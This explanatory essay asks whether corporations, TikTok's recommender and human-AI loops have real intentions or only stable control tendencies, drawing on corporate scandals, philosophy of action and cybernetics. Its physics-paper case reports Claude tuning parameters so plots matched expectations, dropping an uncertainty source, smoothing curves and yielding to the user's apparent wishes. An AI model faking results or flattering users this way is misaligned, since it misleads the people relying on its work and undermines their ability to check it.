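# Corporations, recommender systems and human-AI loops as agents: real intentions or stable control tendencies?

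## What are these systems, and what is being asked about them?

In philosophy and computer science, an agent is something that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of an aim. The standard example is an adult human. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about what else counts as an agent besides individual people and animals, and much of the disagreement is about systems that include people. Corporations are the oldest case. Recommender systems, the software that chooses and orders the items each user of an app or website sees, are a more recent one. The newest is the model-tool-user loop, in which an AI model, the software it operates and the person using it repeatedly respond to one another's outputs.

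People say that all of these systems want things, for example that a bank wants more customers or that a video app is trying to keep its viewers up at night. Such statements may be literally true, or they may be a loose way to describe what the system reliably does, or shorthand for facts about particular people. Which of these is right depends largely on how the systems work in practice.

### Toshiba's profit targets

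Toshiba, the Japanese electronics conglomerate, overstated its profits for seven years under three successive presidents. The overstatement totaled more than 150 billion yen, about a third of its pre-tax profits for the period, according to Bruce Aronson's *Lessons from the Toshiba Scandal* (2022). Top management gave the divisions profit targets, which it called by the English word "Challenges", and senior officials generally treated them as mandatory.

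iTnews' *The Toshiba scandal* describes how one of these targets worked. In January 2009 the personal-computer division forecast a loss of ¥18.4 billion for the half-year that would end two months later. The president, Atsutoshi Nishida, told the division to improve on that by at least ¥10 billion and threatened to sell the unit. By February the forecast had worsened to ¥23.7 billion, and Nishida issued a challenge of ¥16 billion. The division stepped up its sales of computer parts, at high prices, to friendly manufacturers just before the books closed, which produced a temporary profit on paper. It reported a loss of ¥9.2 billion.

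Norio Sasaki became president later that year, and the padding grew. He told investigators that he had thought the overuse of the parts deals unhealthy and had asked the division to reduce them. Hisao Tanaka took over in 2013. *Impact of Toshiba's Fraudulent Accounting* recounts that the overstatement continued until a whistleblower wrote to the financial authorities in early 2015, by which time it had reached nearly all the major divisions.

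The parts of this system are the presidents, the division managers and their staff, and the budgeting routine that connected them. Forecasts went up to a monthly meeting, challenges came down, and reported results went up again and out to shareholders. Identifiable people set the targets, but it is harder to say who chose the method. The investigators had no evidence that Nishida ordered the parts deals, though they did not believe his statement that he did not know about them. The change of managers was also incomplete, because Nishida stayed on as chairman and, according to people familiar with the matter, pressed Sasaki for better results.

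### A TikTok feed

Amy Russell watched TikTok videos about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) for two years, then went to a doctor and received a diagnosis. After that, she wanted to see fewer ADHD videos and more cat videos. She scrolled past the ADHD videos, but they kept appearing, while the cat videos soon disappeared. *TikTok's mental health 'rabbit hole'?* (2025), a Washington Post analysis that ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes her experience.

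The Post collected the viewing histories of nearly 900 American TikTok users, covering 14.8 million videos, and sorted the videos by topic. To measure how strongly a topic persists, it compared how many of the 50 videos before a given video were on the same topic with how many of the 50 after it were. It did this separately for videos the user watched almost to the end and videos the user skipped. On average, users had to skip 1.3 videos to undo the effect of fully watching one about cats or politics, and 2.2 to undo the effect of one about mental health. TikTok called the method incomplete and said it did not reflect how the recommender works.

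This system consists of the viewer, the stock of uploaded videos, the people who make them, and the software that picks among them. According to TikTok, the software retrieves a large number of eligible videos, estimates how likely the viewer is to like, share, comment on or skip each one, combines those estimates into a score, and ranks the videos by score. The viewer's response to the videos shown then becomes data for later estimates.

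The company's general goal was to add daily active users, chiefly by increasing the time they spend in the app and how often they return. This comes from an internal document that The New York Times obtained and *What Makes TikTok Tick* summarises. But there is no sign that anyone decided to show Russell ADHD videos. Stevie Chancellor, a computer scientist the Post interviewed, suggested that heavy viewers of mental-health videos might stay longer or spend more, and also that the effect might be an accident.

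### Two weeks of physics with an AI model

In December 2025 the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz set out to produce a publishable paper in quantum field theory by giving written instructions to Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic. He reports in *Vibe physics* that he did not let himself edit files directly. The model used Claude Code, a program that lets it read and write files and run commands, to compile an old particle-collision simulator, write analysis scripts and draft the text.

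Schwartz had Claude, GPT and Gemini draft a plan, which became 102 tasks. Claude's memory was a folder of summaries: for each task, it read its earlier summary, did the work and wrote a new one for the next round. When the program crashed and Claude lost track of the conversation, Schwartz restarted it and the work continued. He chose the problem and the standard of success, but the intermediate goals came largely from the models' plan, which Claude revised along the way.

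After three days there was a 20-page draft with plots that matched expectations. When Schwartz read it closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters until the plots agreed instead of finding the errors. In one figure it had left out a source of uncertainty because the variation looked too large, and had smoothed the curve. When he pressed it for long enough on a point, it tended to give the answer he seemed to want. He kept checking the work, also using GPT and Gemini as checkers, and after 110 drafts he had a paper he was willing to sign.

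Schwartz writes that the model faked results "hoping I wouldn't notice". Taken literally, this attributes to the model an intention to deceive. The same events also fit a description that doesn't assume this intention: he objected less to drafts that met his expectations, and the model's output moved towards drafts of that kind.

### The basic concepts

Russell's trouble with her feed illustrates belief, desire and intention. Her belief that skipping a video will bring fewer like it is a state that represents how things are. Her desire for a feed with 10 to 30 per cent cat videos is a state that favours some outcome. A person can have many desires at once and act on few of them. An intention is a state that represents an outcome or plan, commits its holder to it and guides the choice of means. If Russell forms the intention to clear her feed, she stops considering whether to do it and starts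 considering how, such as by skipping videos, pressing "not interested" or resetting the feed.

"Goal" is a looser word, used for any outcome towards which behaviour is directed, whether or not anyone intends it. In machine learning, an objective is the quantity that engineers train an algorithm to raise or lower. It is distinct from the engineers' reasons for choosing it and from what the finished system brings about. Philosophers use "group agent" for an organised group that is held to have beliefs, aims and actions of its own.

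Feedback occurs when a system's output returns to it as input, either directly or through its surroundings. All three episodes involve feedback, but feedback alone does not show that a system has a purpose, as a household thermostat illustrates. The owner sets the dial to 20 degrees. A sensor measures the air temperature, and when the reading falls below 20, a switch starts the furnace. The furnace warms the air, the reading rises, and the switch turns the furnace off. If somebody opens a window in winter, the furnace runs for longer. The sensor reading is the controlled variable, the quantity that the system keeps near a particular value. The cold draught is a disturbance, an outside influence that would change that quantity if the system did nothing.

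Now suppose the owner replaces the thermostat with a wood stove and a thermometer, and adds a log whenever the reading drops below 20. The feedback loop has the same form, and the two temperature records could be identical. But the owner wants a warm room, and few people would say the same of the thermostat, except perhaps as a convenient manner of speaking. Feedback cannot explain this difference, because both cases have it. The difference shows when a lamp next to the sensor keeps the reading high. The thermostat leaves the furnace off while the rest of the room goes cold, because nothing in it represents the room separately from the reading. The owner would start to shiver, suspect the thermometer and add a log anyway.

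Feedback can amplify a change rather than hold something steady. When a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker, it picks up its own sound, and the noise grows into a howl. The growth of a topic in a TikTok feed may be more like that howl than like a thermostat keeping a room at a set temperature. A viewer watches one video, the app shows her more like it, and she watches some of those. So the fact that a system responds to its user does not show that it controls anything.

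### Three claims that people run together

When someone says that Toshiba was determined to report a profit, the sentence can carry any of three claims.

One possibility is that the company had a real intention. On this view, something in its organisation, perhaps its budgets and the decisions of its management meetings together, represented the outcome, committed the company to it and guided the choice of means. This is a stronger claim than ascribing an as-if intention, which people do for convenience, without claiming that the system really has one. The line between real and as-if intentions is disputed, partly because of Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

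A more modest claim is that Toshiba had a stable control tendency, which is a lasting disposition to bring a variable, here reported profit, back towards some value or range by changing what it did when something disturbed that variable. A system can have such a tendency without an inner picture of the outcome or a commitment to it, as a thermostat does. Testing whether Toshiba had one would mean disturbing reported profit and seeing whether the company compensated.

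The remaining claim is that only the parts had aims. On this view, Nishida wanted better figures, division heads wanted to keep their divisions, and "Toshiba wanted" is shorthand for the sum of these aims. The view is compatible with corporate behavior that persists for decades. The consumer-goods company P&G has raised its dividend for 70 consecutive years (P&G, 2026), far longer than one set of directors could serve, but each board may have preferred not to be the one that broke the record.

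These claims are easy to confuse because they often predict the same behaviour as long as nothing changes. Some of them can also be true together. A system with real intentions may also have control tendencies, and a control tendency can arise from parts that each have their own aims. The parts-only view conflicts with the control claim where the tendency would persist even if the individuals wanted something different.

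### What each claim predicts after an intervention

Managers, regulators and users mostly want to know what will happen if they change something. On that the claims come apart.

| Claim | New people, same targets and reports | Someone blocks a familiar method | Someone removes the target or the measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system has a real intention | Pursuit continues until the system itself revises its plan | The system finds other means, including new ones | Pursuit may continue, with some other way of judging success |
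| The system has a stable control tendency | Pursuit continues while the feedback loop is intact | The system compensates, but only with responses already open to it | Pursuit stops or drifts |
| Only the parts have aims | Behaviour changes if the newcomers want something different | Individuals who still want the result look for another way | Individuals who still want the result carry on as best they can |

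The American bank Wells Fargo tried one of these remedies, dismissing staff, for years before it turned to another, removing sales goals. Its retail arm raised the goals every year, passed them down to the branches and ranked staff against them on scorecards updated daily. Some employees opened accounts that customers had not authorised. *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), by the bank's independent directors, found that the bank usually dismissed offenders, and about 5,300 people lost their jobs this way. Ordinary staff turnover was also high, at 30 per cent or more in every twelve-month period from 2011 to 2015. In 2013 the bank replaced a January sales campaign that regional leaders had criticised with a longer one, which some witnesses described as little more than a change of name. In September 2016 it announced that it would abolish the sales goals. The directors concluded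 that the only definitive cure was to stop using such goals to put pressure on staff.

This is strong evidence against the idea that the characters of particular branch employees caused the trouble. It is weaker evidence against the parts-only view as a whole, because the people who set the goals kept their positions. Carrie Tolstedt ran the retail arm from 2007 and resisted changes to the sales model for most of the following decade. The figures on account quality are similarly hard to interpret. The share of new accounts in which customers deposited more than a trivial sum fell from about 90 per cent in 2005 to below 80 per cent in 2012, then rose above 95 per cent by 2016. It began to recover when the goals started growing more slowly, but by then the bank was also working harder to catch misconduct.

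Regulators have taken up the choice in TikTok's case. In 2026 the European Commission, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, objected to the feed's "rabbit hole effect" under the EU's Digital Services Act. It wants TikTok to rely more on users' explicit preferences and to "disable viewing time as an indicator", as quoted in Engadget's *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules*. TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate".

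The proposed remedy is to stop using viewing time as feedback. If the tendency to favour certain topics comes from a feedback loop based on viewing time, this should weaken it, unless likes and repeat visits carry much the same information. If the tendency comes from employees who want more daily use, they will have a motive to find a substitute signal. If the recommender had a real intention to keep people watching, it would look for a substitute without the employees' help.

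Schwartz tried remedies of both kinds on a small scale. He gave Claude standing instructions never to skip steps and to admit when it did not know something, and found that these helped a little but not enough. Line-by-line checks by him and other models caught far more, because an unjustified result no longer passed as finished. His account covers one project and includes no controlled comparison. It fits a model that produced whatever output ended the objections, but it would also fit one that intended to please him and had found that its old way of doing so no longer worked.

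## What would a real intention require?

Whether Toshiba, a TikTok feed or Claude could have a real intention depends partly on what an intention is. Philosophers have studied intention mainly in individual people, and they begin with three uses of the word. A woman may intend to write a book review next month, open the book with the intention of reviewing it, or type the review intentionally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), the field's main task is to find what unites these uses.

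### Reasons, causes and plans

In *Intention*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, when it asks for the person's reason for acting. The question does not apply if the person was unaware of doing the action, or if the movement was a muscular jerk while falling asleep. "For no particular reason" is an acceptable answer, though the question would not exist if nobody ever gave a different one. In her view, calling an action intentional does not report an extra event that accompanied it.

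Her best-known example is a man who is moving his arm up and down, pumping water, refilling a house's water supply and poisoning the people who live there. If asked why he is moving his arm, he can say that he is pumping, and if asked why he is pumping, he can say that he is refilling the supply. His answers arrange the descriptions of a single action from means to end.

Suppose the man knows about the poison but says he doesn't care about it and is only doing his job. Anscombe does not count this among the answers that show an action is intentional, though she also asks whether a man can settle what he intends just by what he says. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the poisoning as intentional even though he neither intended nor wanted it. This disagreement matters for organisations, where many people may foresee a harm that none of them aims at.

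Another of her examples shows how an intention differs from a belief. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If list and basket disagree, the shopper changes the basket, while the detective changes the list. Philosophers now call this a difference in direction of fit, as Thompson (1998) explains in *Intention*. Toshiba's forecasts worked like the detective's list, since managers revised them when a division's losses grew. A challenge from the president was supposed to work like the shopper's list and make managers change the results. So a number in a budget or a computer's memory can be part of an intention only if the system tries to correct a mismatch by changing the world.

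Donald Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, argued that a person's reasons for an action also cause it, a view he first defended in 1963. He used the term "primary reason" for a pro attitude (a desire, value or other favourable attitude) towards actions of some kind, together with a belief that this action is of that kind. In his example, he flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light, and unknowingly alerts a prowler. Flipping the switch and alerting the prowler are the same action under two descriptions, but his reason explains it only as flipping the switch.

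Davidson argued for the causal link on the grounds that a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. James may want to please his mother and believe that going to church will please her, but go for the music. Davidson thought the "because" in "he went because of the music" stays obscure unless it means that this reason caused him to go.

The main difficulty comes from one of Davidson's own examples, which Speaks (2004) reproduces in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and knows that loosening his grip would do it. This so unnerves him that his grip loosens. A matching desire and belief caused the movement, but he did not let go intentionally. The usual reply is that the desire and belief must cause the action in the right way, either by continuing to guide the movement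 or by bringing about the result according to a plan. That leaves "guide" to be explained, but an observer can at least look for guidance. For example, a person lowering a rope on purpose will correct for a gust of wind.

Davidson first thought that the phrase "the intention with which he did it" did not refer to any state. He later saw intending as the basic notion on which the other notions of intention depend. Someone can intend to write a review before taking any step towards it, so an intention cannot just be a feature of an action already under way.

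Michael Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, started from these intentions about the future. He argued that people are planning creatures and that their intentions are usually parts of larger plans, which coordinate what they do at different times and with one another. This gives intentions roles that desires and beliefs do not have. Intentions normally persist, exclude rival options and raise the question of how to carry them out. A traveller who has decided to take the morning train normally stops weighing it against the afternoon one, turns down a breakfast meeting that would make her miss it, and starts to work out how to get to the station.

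Intentions differ from desires most clearly in that they rule out conflicting intentions. Bratman can rationally want to play basketball today and also want to finish a paper today, even if he knows he cannot do both. But intending both would be irrational, because he could not carry out the whole plan if his beliefs are true.

Bratman argued that someone can do something intentionally without having intended to do it. In his example, an ambidextrous player tries two video games at once, one with each hand, aiming a missile at a target in each. He knows that the machines are linked so that he cannot hit both targets, but playing both improves his chance of hitting one. If he hits the left target through skill, he hits it intentionally. But if he also intended to hit it, he must equally have intended to hit the right one, and he would have had two intentions that he knew were incompatible.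 That would be irrational, yet his strategy is sensible, so Bratman concludes that he had neither intention. He intended something, but not to hit the left target. Skilful pursuit of an outcome by a company or an algorithm therefore does not prove that it intends to bring that outcome about.

### Roles and patterns

These accounts describe what an intention does in a person's life, but not what a company or a machine would need in order to have one. Functionalists identify a mental state by what typically produces it, how it interacts with other states, and what behaviour results. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, takes the core of the view to be explaining an animal's action by supposing that it wants a goal and thinks the action is a way to get it. For intentions, a functionalist can add the planning roles that Bratman described.

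If a state counts as an intention only because of its role, it doesn't matter what the system is made of. Christian List, who developed a theory of group agents with Philip Pettit, holds that agency can exist in biological, social or electronic hardware, according to Fourie's *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026). Critics of functionalism find this too permissive. They imagine a population in which each person follows a few simple rules, so that together they reproduce the roles of the cells in a brain. It seems absurd that the population as a whole would then feel pain.

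The best answer is that such a population might feel nothing and still have an intention, because it could contain a plan that survives changes of personnel, rules out other plans and directs what people do next. The example is therefore a stronger objection to functionalism about pain than to functionalism about intention, unless intending requires consciousness, which a critic would have to argue for separately.

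In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) described three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, people use its material make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, they assume it will work as designed, which is how almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, they treat it as rational, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and predict that it will act on them. Dennett argued that any system whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and extensively from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense. This view, often called interpretationism, does not depend on finding a separate inner state for each belief or desire.

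In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) responded to the worry that beliefs, on this view, are only a useful fiction. His example is a frame of ten rows of 90 dots, each black or white. Transmitting the frame exactly, dot by dot, takes 900 bits. If the dots form regular bars, a shorter message can give the pattern (ten black, ten white and so on) and list the exceptions. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, even if no one can come up with that description.

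Dennett did not calculate how much noise a pattern can survive, but information theory gives an answer. If a faulty printer flips each dot with probability *p*, the most efficient list of exceptions takes on average about 900 × H(*p*) bits, where

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

At 1 per cent noise, specifying the errors takes about 73 bits, plus a short description of the bars. At 25 per cent it takes about 730 bits, so using the pattern still saves some bits. At 50 per cent no pattern remains, and it takes the full 900 bits.

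Dennett applied the idea to minds using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to one simple rule. In principle, somebody could build a chess-playing computer on such a grid, using about ten trillion cells. An observer could predict its moves perfectly by applying the rule to every cell at every step. The observer could also assume that the computer will make the best move available, which would take far less work but sometimes give the wrong answer. For Dennett, beliefs and desires are real because they pick out patterns that make this easier kind of prediction possible, in people as well as in the chess computer.

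The criterion allows two conflicting patterns in the same data. In Dennett's example, Brown and Jones each have a compact and generally successful interpretation of a woman called Ella, but they sometimes disagree, possibly even about whether she will decide to kill herself. Each treats his own failed predictions as noise. Dennett held that there may be no deeper fact about which of them has described her real beliefs. On this view, a company could have an intention under one good interpretation and lack it under another.

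The most common objection to interpretationism is that it attributes intentions even to thermostats. Dennett wrote that a thermostat will turn off the boiler once it comes to believe the room is warm enough, and he applied the same strategy to clams, apple trees and lightning. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) strengthens the objection by showing that every system has some interpretation in terms of goals and beliefs, though that interpretation may be trivial.

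Bennett, who was broadly on Dennett's side, sensibly replied that people are justified in ascribing beliefs and desires only where doing so unites episodes that otherwise have nothing relevant in common. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. That rule already covers the behaviour, so saying that the creature wants food adds nothing. But when an animal stalks, digs or steals depending on the situation, its actions share no single trigger or kind of movement, though each would usually get it food.

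A thermostat fails this condition, because "switches the furnace on below 20 degrees" already describes everything it does. Saying that it wants warmth would make the description longer, so the reply also fits Dennett's point about compression. The drawback is that being a believer becomes a matter of degree. Bennett accepted this, and pointed out that some things can still fail to qualify as believers at all.

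### Consciousness and life

John Searle thought that predictive success was the wrong test for intentionality, the property of a mental state being about something. Beliefs and perceptions have this property, as do intentions. *The Rediscovery of the Mind* counts intrinsic intentionality, like conscious experience, among the biological features of the physical world. A thirsty woman's desire for water is about water whether or not anyone interprets her that way. When people say that a thermostat perceives the cold, they describe it as if it had such a state, but it has none. Manuel Velasquez has made the same distinction between people and corporations.

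The most serious objection to this position is that it assumes what it should prove. *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, a critical review of Searle's book in the London Review of Books, identifies a supposed gulf between mental and physical phenomena as the basis of his attacks on artificial intelligence and cognitive psychology. But Searle agreed that brains are physical. If interactions among physical parts give a brain its intentionality, he needed to explain which interactions do this and why a computer or a company could not have them, not just repeat that brains have intrinsic intentionality and machines have only as-if intentionality.

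The best defence of Searle's distinction between intrinsic and as-if intentionality is a regress argument. If a thermostat has beliefs only because an observer ascribes them, the observer's own thoughts cannot all exist in that way, or each observer would need another. So some intentionality must be intrinsic. An interpretationist can reject the starting premise, because for Dennett a pattern is there whether or not anyone has noticed it. Even if the argument works, it doesn't show which systems have intrinsic intentionality, since a computer that really did ascribe beliefs to things would end the regress just as well as a person. The distinction therefore makes sense, but it is not enough to settle any disputed case.

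Enactivists, who explain minds through the activity of living things, do offer a criterion. Fourie reports three conditions that they regard as jointly necessary and sufficient for agency:

- Individuality: the system marks itself off from its surroundings by its own activity, so its boundary does not depend on where an observer draws it.
- Normativity: the system's own conditions of existence set standards by which things go well or badly for it.
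- Interactional asymmetry: the system actively regulates its exchanges with its environment, and does not merely undergo them.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar is a simple case. It builds and repairs its own membrane, dies without food, and propels itself.

Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros applied these conditions to large language models and concluded that current models are not agents, as Fourie notes. The models fail individuality because writing text does nothing to build or repair them, and they fail normativity because the standards for good output come from the engineers who train them. Interactional asymmetry is harder to judge now that models work inside software that lets them act. In Schwartz's physics project, Claude chose and ran its own commands for long stretches, although Schwartz restarted it after a crash.

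The conditions look too strict as an account of intention, though. A patient on a ventilator depends on machines and nurses to stay alive, and she can still plan a letter to her daughter. Hunger strikers form intentions that work against their own survival. Enactivists can reply that people also sustain habits, relationships and ways of life, which have norms beyond staying alive. That is plausible for people, but it makes other systems harder to exclude. A company also sustains itself, by earning revenue and replacing staff who leave, and it can cease to exist if it does this badly.

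### A checklist

No argument so far has settled which account is right, but all of them bear on what to look for. Five questions can be put to any system:

- Representation of the outcome. Does something in the system stand for the outcome, as distinct from the signal that it happens to be receiving, and does the system treat a mismatch as something to correct in the world?
- Commitment over time. Once the system has settled on a plan, does it keep to it through minor changes and reject options that would conflict with it?
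- Flexible choice of means. If someone blocks the usual method, does the system find another, including one that nobody prepared for it?
- Sensitivity to reasons. Does the system change course when it gets evidence that its plan will fail, or that success would damage something else it aims at?
- A goal of its own. Can the system adopt, rank and drop goals, or does the goal stay in place only because someone outside put it there?

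Representation, commitment and choice of means follow from the definition of an intention. Sensitivity to reasons separates an intention from a fixed routine. Anscombe observed that a man cannot do one thing in order to bring about another if he accepts that the other won't happen. The last question is whose intention it is. A goal that comes from outside can still be an agent's own, since employees get many of their goals from employers, but an employee can also come to reject one.

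| | Thermostat | Chess program | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation of the outcome | No, only a setting and a reading | Yes, as positions on a board | Yes |
| Commitment over time | No, the setting lasts but there is no plan | Weak, it typically searches afresh at each move | Yes, with lapses |
| Flexible choice of means | No, it has one switch | Yes, within the legal moves | Yes |
| Sensitivity to reasons | No | Partly, to reasons for a move but not to reasons against winning | Yes, imperfectly |
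| A goal of its own | No, the owner sets it | No, the designers chose it | Usually |

The accounts disagree about the chess program. Dennett would say that it really does want to win, because assuming so is by far the best way to predict its moves. Searle would say that even a program that passed every test might have only as-if intentions. An enactivist would object that the chess program fails the test in the last row of the table.

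Learning changes that row less than one might expect. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes how AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, found new moves by playing against itself, without human examples. It learned how to win, but its designers had set winning as its goal. Chai and Railton say that people still specify most of the goals of present AI systems, while the systems form sub-goals and plans. They think nothing in the idea of agency requires this arrangement.

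They also treat agency as a profile of capacities that come in degrees, and they grant even a robot vacuum cleaner a modest degree of agency. The checklist is best read in the same way. People do not pass every item each time they act. They drum their fingers for no reason, forget their plans and follow orders without thinking. A single lapse by a company or an AI model is therefore weak evidence that it has no intentions. Repeated failure on the same item is stronger evidence, especially when someone has deliberately blocked the system's usual method or shown it that its plan will not work.

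## What is a stable control tendency, and how can it be tested?

A thermostat fails every item on that checklist, yet it keeps a room near 20 degrees through draughts and cold nights. Saying that a company or a video feed has a stable control tendency means only that it has this kind of ability. The idea comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which grew out of weapons research in the 1940s.

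### Purpose as the correction of errors

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it (Pickering, *The Birth of Cybernetics*). The work led to a short paper with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), which called behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the behaving object "reaches a definite correlation in time ..." with something else. The paper counted a target-seeking torpedo as purposeful in itself, but not a clock, which is designed for a purpose but whose hands do not move towards any final condition.

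The torpedo qualifies because it steers by negative feedback. It uses its error, the gap between where it is heading and where the target is, to correct its course and reduce that error. If the correction is too strong or too late, the torpedo overshoots, corrects too far the other way and swings more and more widely. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more widely as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills. The researchers suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement, so their definition at least produced a hypothesis that physiologists could test.

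The philosopher Richard Taylor thought the definitions were far too broad. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he pointed out that even a motionless object "behaves", as the paper defined the word, if things around it move. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, describes two of his counterexamples to the definition of purpose. A roulette wheel weighted on one side tends to stop in one place, which is a final condition. A clock that happens to break at midnight on 1 January has reached a definite correlation with an event. Both would count as purposeful. Taylor also raised the problem of goals that have no location in the environment. Ralph Barton Perry had illustrated it in 1918 with someone hunting for a pin where there may be no pin. If there is no pin, the search cannot be guided by signals from it.

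Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor in *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*. According to Nahas, they insisted that people must be able to recognise purpose from the act itself, without speculating about the structure of the thing that acts. They accepted the weighted roulette wheel and put it, along with the compass needle, in a new class of passive purposeful behaviour.

That concession went too far, since a torpedo, unlike a weighted wheel, corrects its course. The broken clock suggests a better reply, which is that evidence for control has to come from disturbances. A single stoppage at midnight is no evidence of a tendency, because nobody knows whether the clock would still have stopped at midnight if something had delayed it. A torpedo still heads for the ship after a current pushes it off course. The missing pin is also less of a problem if the system compares what it senses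 with a stored reference value. A thermostat's setting of 20 degrees exists even when no room in the house is that warm.

The philosopher Hans Jonas complained instead that cyberneticians confused serving a purpose with carrying one out. The torpedo's user chooses its target, but the torpedo can still have a control tendency, because someone else can choose the reference value.

### How much a system can hold steady

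The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby argued that a regulator can succeed only if it has enough different responses for the different situations it faces, a principle he called the law of requisite variety. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which applies cybernetics to AI agents, measures variety as the logarithm of the number of states an observer can tell apart. If the environment has variety V(E) and the regulator V(R), the variety remaining in the outcome is at least V(E) − V(R).

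Suppose a system faces eight possible disturbances, and any given response leads to a different outcome for each one. With only one response, the system has eight possible outcomes. With two, it can reduce these to four at best (in bits, 3 for the disturbances minus 1 for the responses leaves 2 for the outcomes). It needs eight responses to reach the same outcome every time.

A control tendency works only within limits, so a failure outside them does not show that the tendency is absent. A thermostat connected only to a furnace cannot cool a house in a heatwave, but it still controls the temperature in winter. Anyone who claims that a company holds its profits steady should specify which disturbances the company counteracts and how.

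Ashby also described ultrastable systems, which have two feedback loops. In Wang and colleagues' version, a fast loop keeps the variable within an acceptable range, and a slow loop revises the range if the variable keeps leaving it. A firm that struggles to meet a sales target for three years and then lowers the target would fit. An observer who averaged sales over the whole period might conclude that the firm had no target, when it had two, one after the other.

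### The test for the controlled variable

The American control theorist William Powers turned these ideas into an experimental procedure. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, sat practised subjects in front of a screen with a control stick. In one experiment the screen showed four bars side by side, and a computer pushed each bar up and down with its own random disturbance. The stick moved all four bars at once, two in one direction and two in the other. Powers asked the subject to pick any one bar and hold it steady. The stick moved constantly, so its movements did not make it obvious which bar the subject had picked. The following steps would find it:

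1. Guess the variable, for example the height of the third bar.
2. Disturb it. Powers's subjects could not sense the disturbances except through the movement of the bars.
3. Work out how far the variable would have moved without control, and compare this with how far it did move. On Powers's scale, zero means no control and negative numbers mean that the subject's actions steadied the bar. The chosen bar typically scored between −4 and −9, and the others between −1 and +1 in short runs.
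4. Find the pathway by which the system senses the variable and the one by which it acts on it. Here the subject saw the bar and moved the stick.
5. Block the pathway and see whether control fails. When Powers covered the chosen bar with a strip of cardboard, the subject lost control of it. Covering the other bars made no difference.

If the variable moves as far as it would have without control, the guess was wrong, but the system may still be controlling something else. Powers later asked subjects to hold some other aspect of the display constant, without saying which. Some kept two bars level with each other. The bars moved up and down together, so a test of either bar alone would have found no control. Outside the laboratory, there are more candidate variables. With a video app, for example, a researcher might guess that the controlled variable is time spent watching, and use a reminder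 to go to sleep as the disturbance.

Powers also asked people to hold a single bar in "some other position", and they chose a height and held it there just as steadily. He identified purpose with this kind of inner reference value. He argued that processes inside the organism set the value in living things, while users set it from outside in artificial control systems. His test does not distinguish between values set in these two ways. A thermostat would pass all five steps, including the last, because insulating its sensor would ruin its control of the room's temperature. Passing the test is therefore good evidence of a control tendency, but not of an intention.

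### The arithmetic of control

The simplest kind of controller is proportional, which means that it acts in proportion to the error. Let *x* be the distance of the variable from its reference value, *d* the distance a disturbance would move it if the system did nothing, and *a* the effect of the system's action. Then

*x* = *d* + *a*, and *a* = −*Gx*,

where *G*, the gain, is the amount of correction for each unit of error. Putting the second equation into the first gives *x* = *d* − *Gx*, so

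*x* = *d*/(1 + *G*), and *a* = −*Gd*/(1 + *G*).

For a disturbance of 10, this gives:

| Gain *G* | Movement of the variable | Effect of the system's action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | −5 |
| 9 | 1 | −9 |
| 30 | 0.32 | −9.68 |
| 99 | 0.1 | −9.9 |

At a gain of 9, the variable moves by 1 instead of 10. It cannot return all the way, because a proportional controller acts only while some error remains. Powers estimated that most of his practised subjects had a gain of at least 30, so only about 3 per cent of a disturbance went uncorrected. If the feedback is positive, the system pushes the variable further in the direction of the error. Half a unit of push for each unit of error turns a disturbance of 10 into a movement of 20. With a full unit or more, the movement grows without stopping, like the sound from the howling microphone.

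Good control produces strange correlations. In Powers's experiments, subjects used a stick to control a bar against a disturbance they could sense only through the bar. The disturbance's correlation with the bar was usually below 0.1, but its correlation with the stick was usually above 0.99 in magnitude.

In the equations above, the variable follows the disturbance perfectly on a smaller scale, so their correlation is 1. In real systems it can be much lower, because they measure their variables with some error and a high-gain system acts on that error too. Suppose the disturbance has a standard deviation of 10 and the sensor's errors, which are unrelated to it, have a standard deviation of 1. At a gain of 99, the disturbance contributes only 0.1 to the standard deviation of *x*, while the sensor's errors contribute about 1. The variable's correlation with the disturbance is then about 0.1,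 and the action's is about −0.995. At a gain of 9, the variable's correlation would be 0.74. A correlation near zero is therefore a sign of strong control, but weaker control can exist without it. Delays can also lower the variable's correlation, because the remaining error then depends more on how fast the disturbance is changing than on how large it is.

The same thing happens in a well-heated house. Indoor temperature hardly varies with the weather, but fuel use closely follows the weather. An analyst who looked only for correlations might conclude that neither the weather nor the furnace affects indoor temperature.

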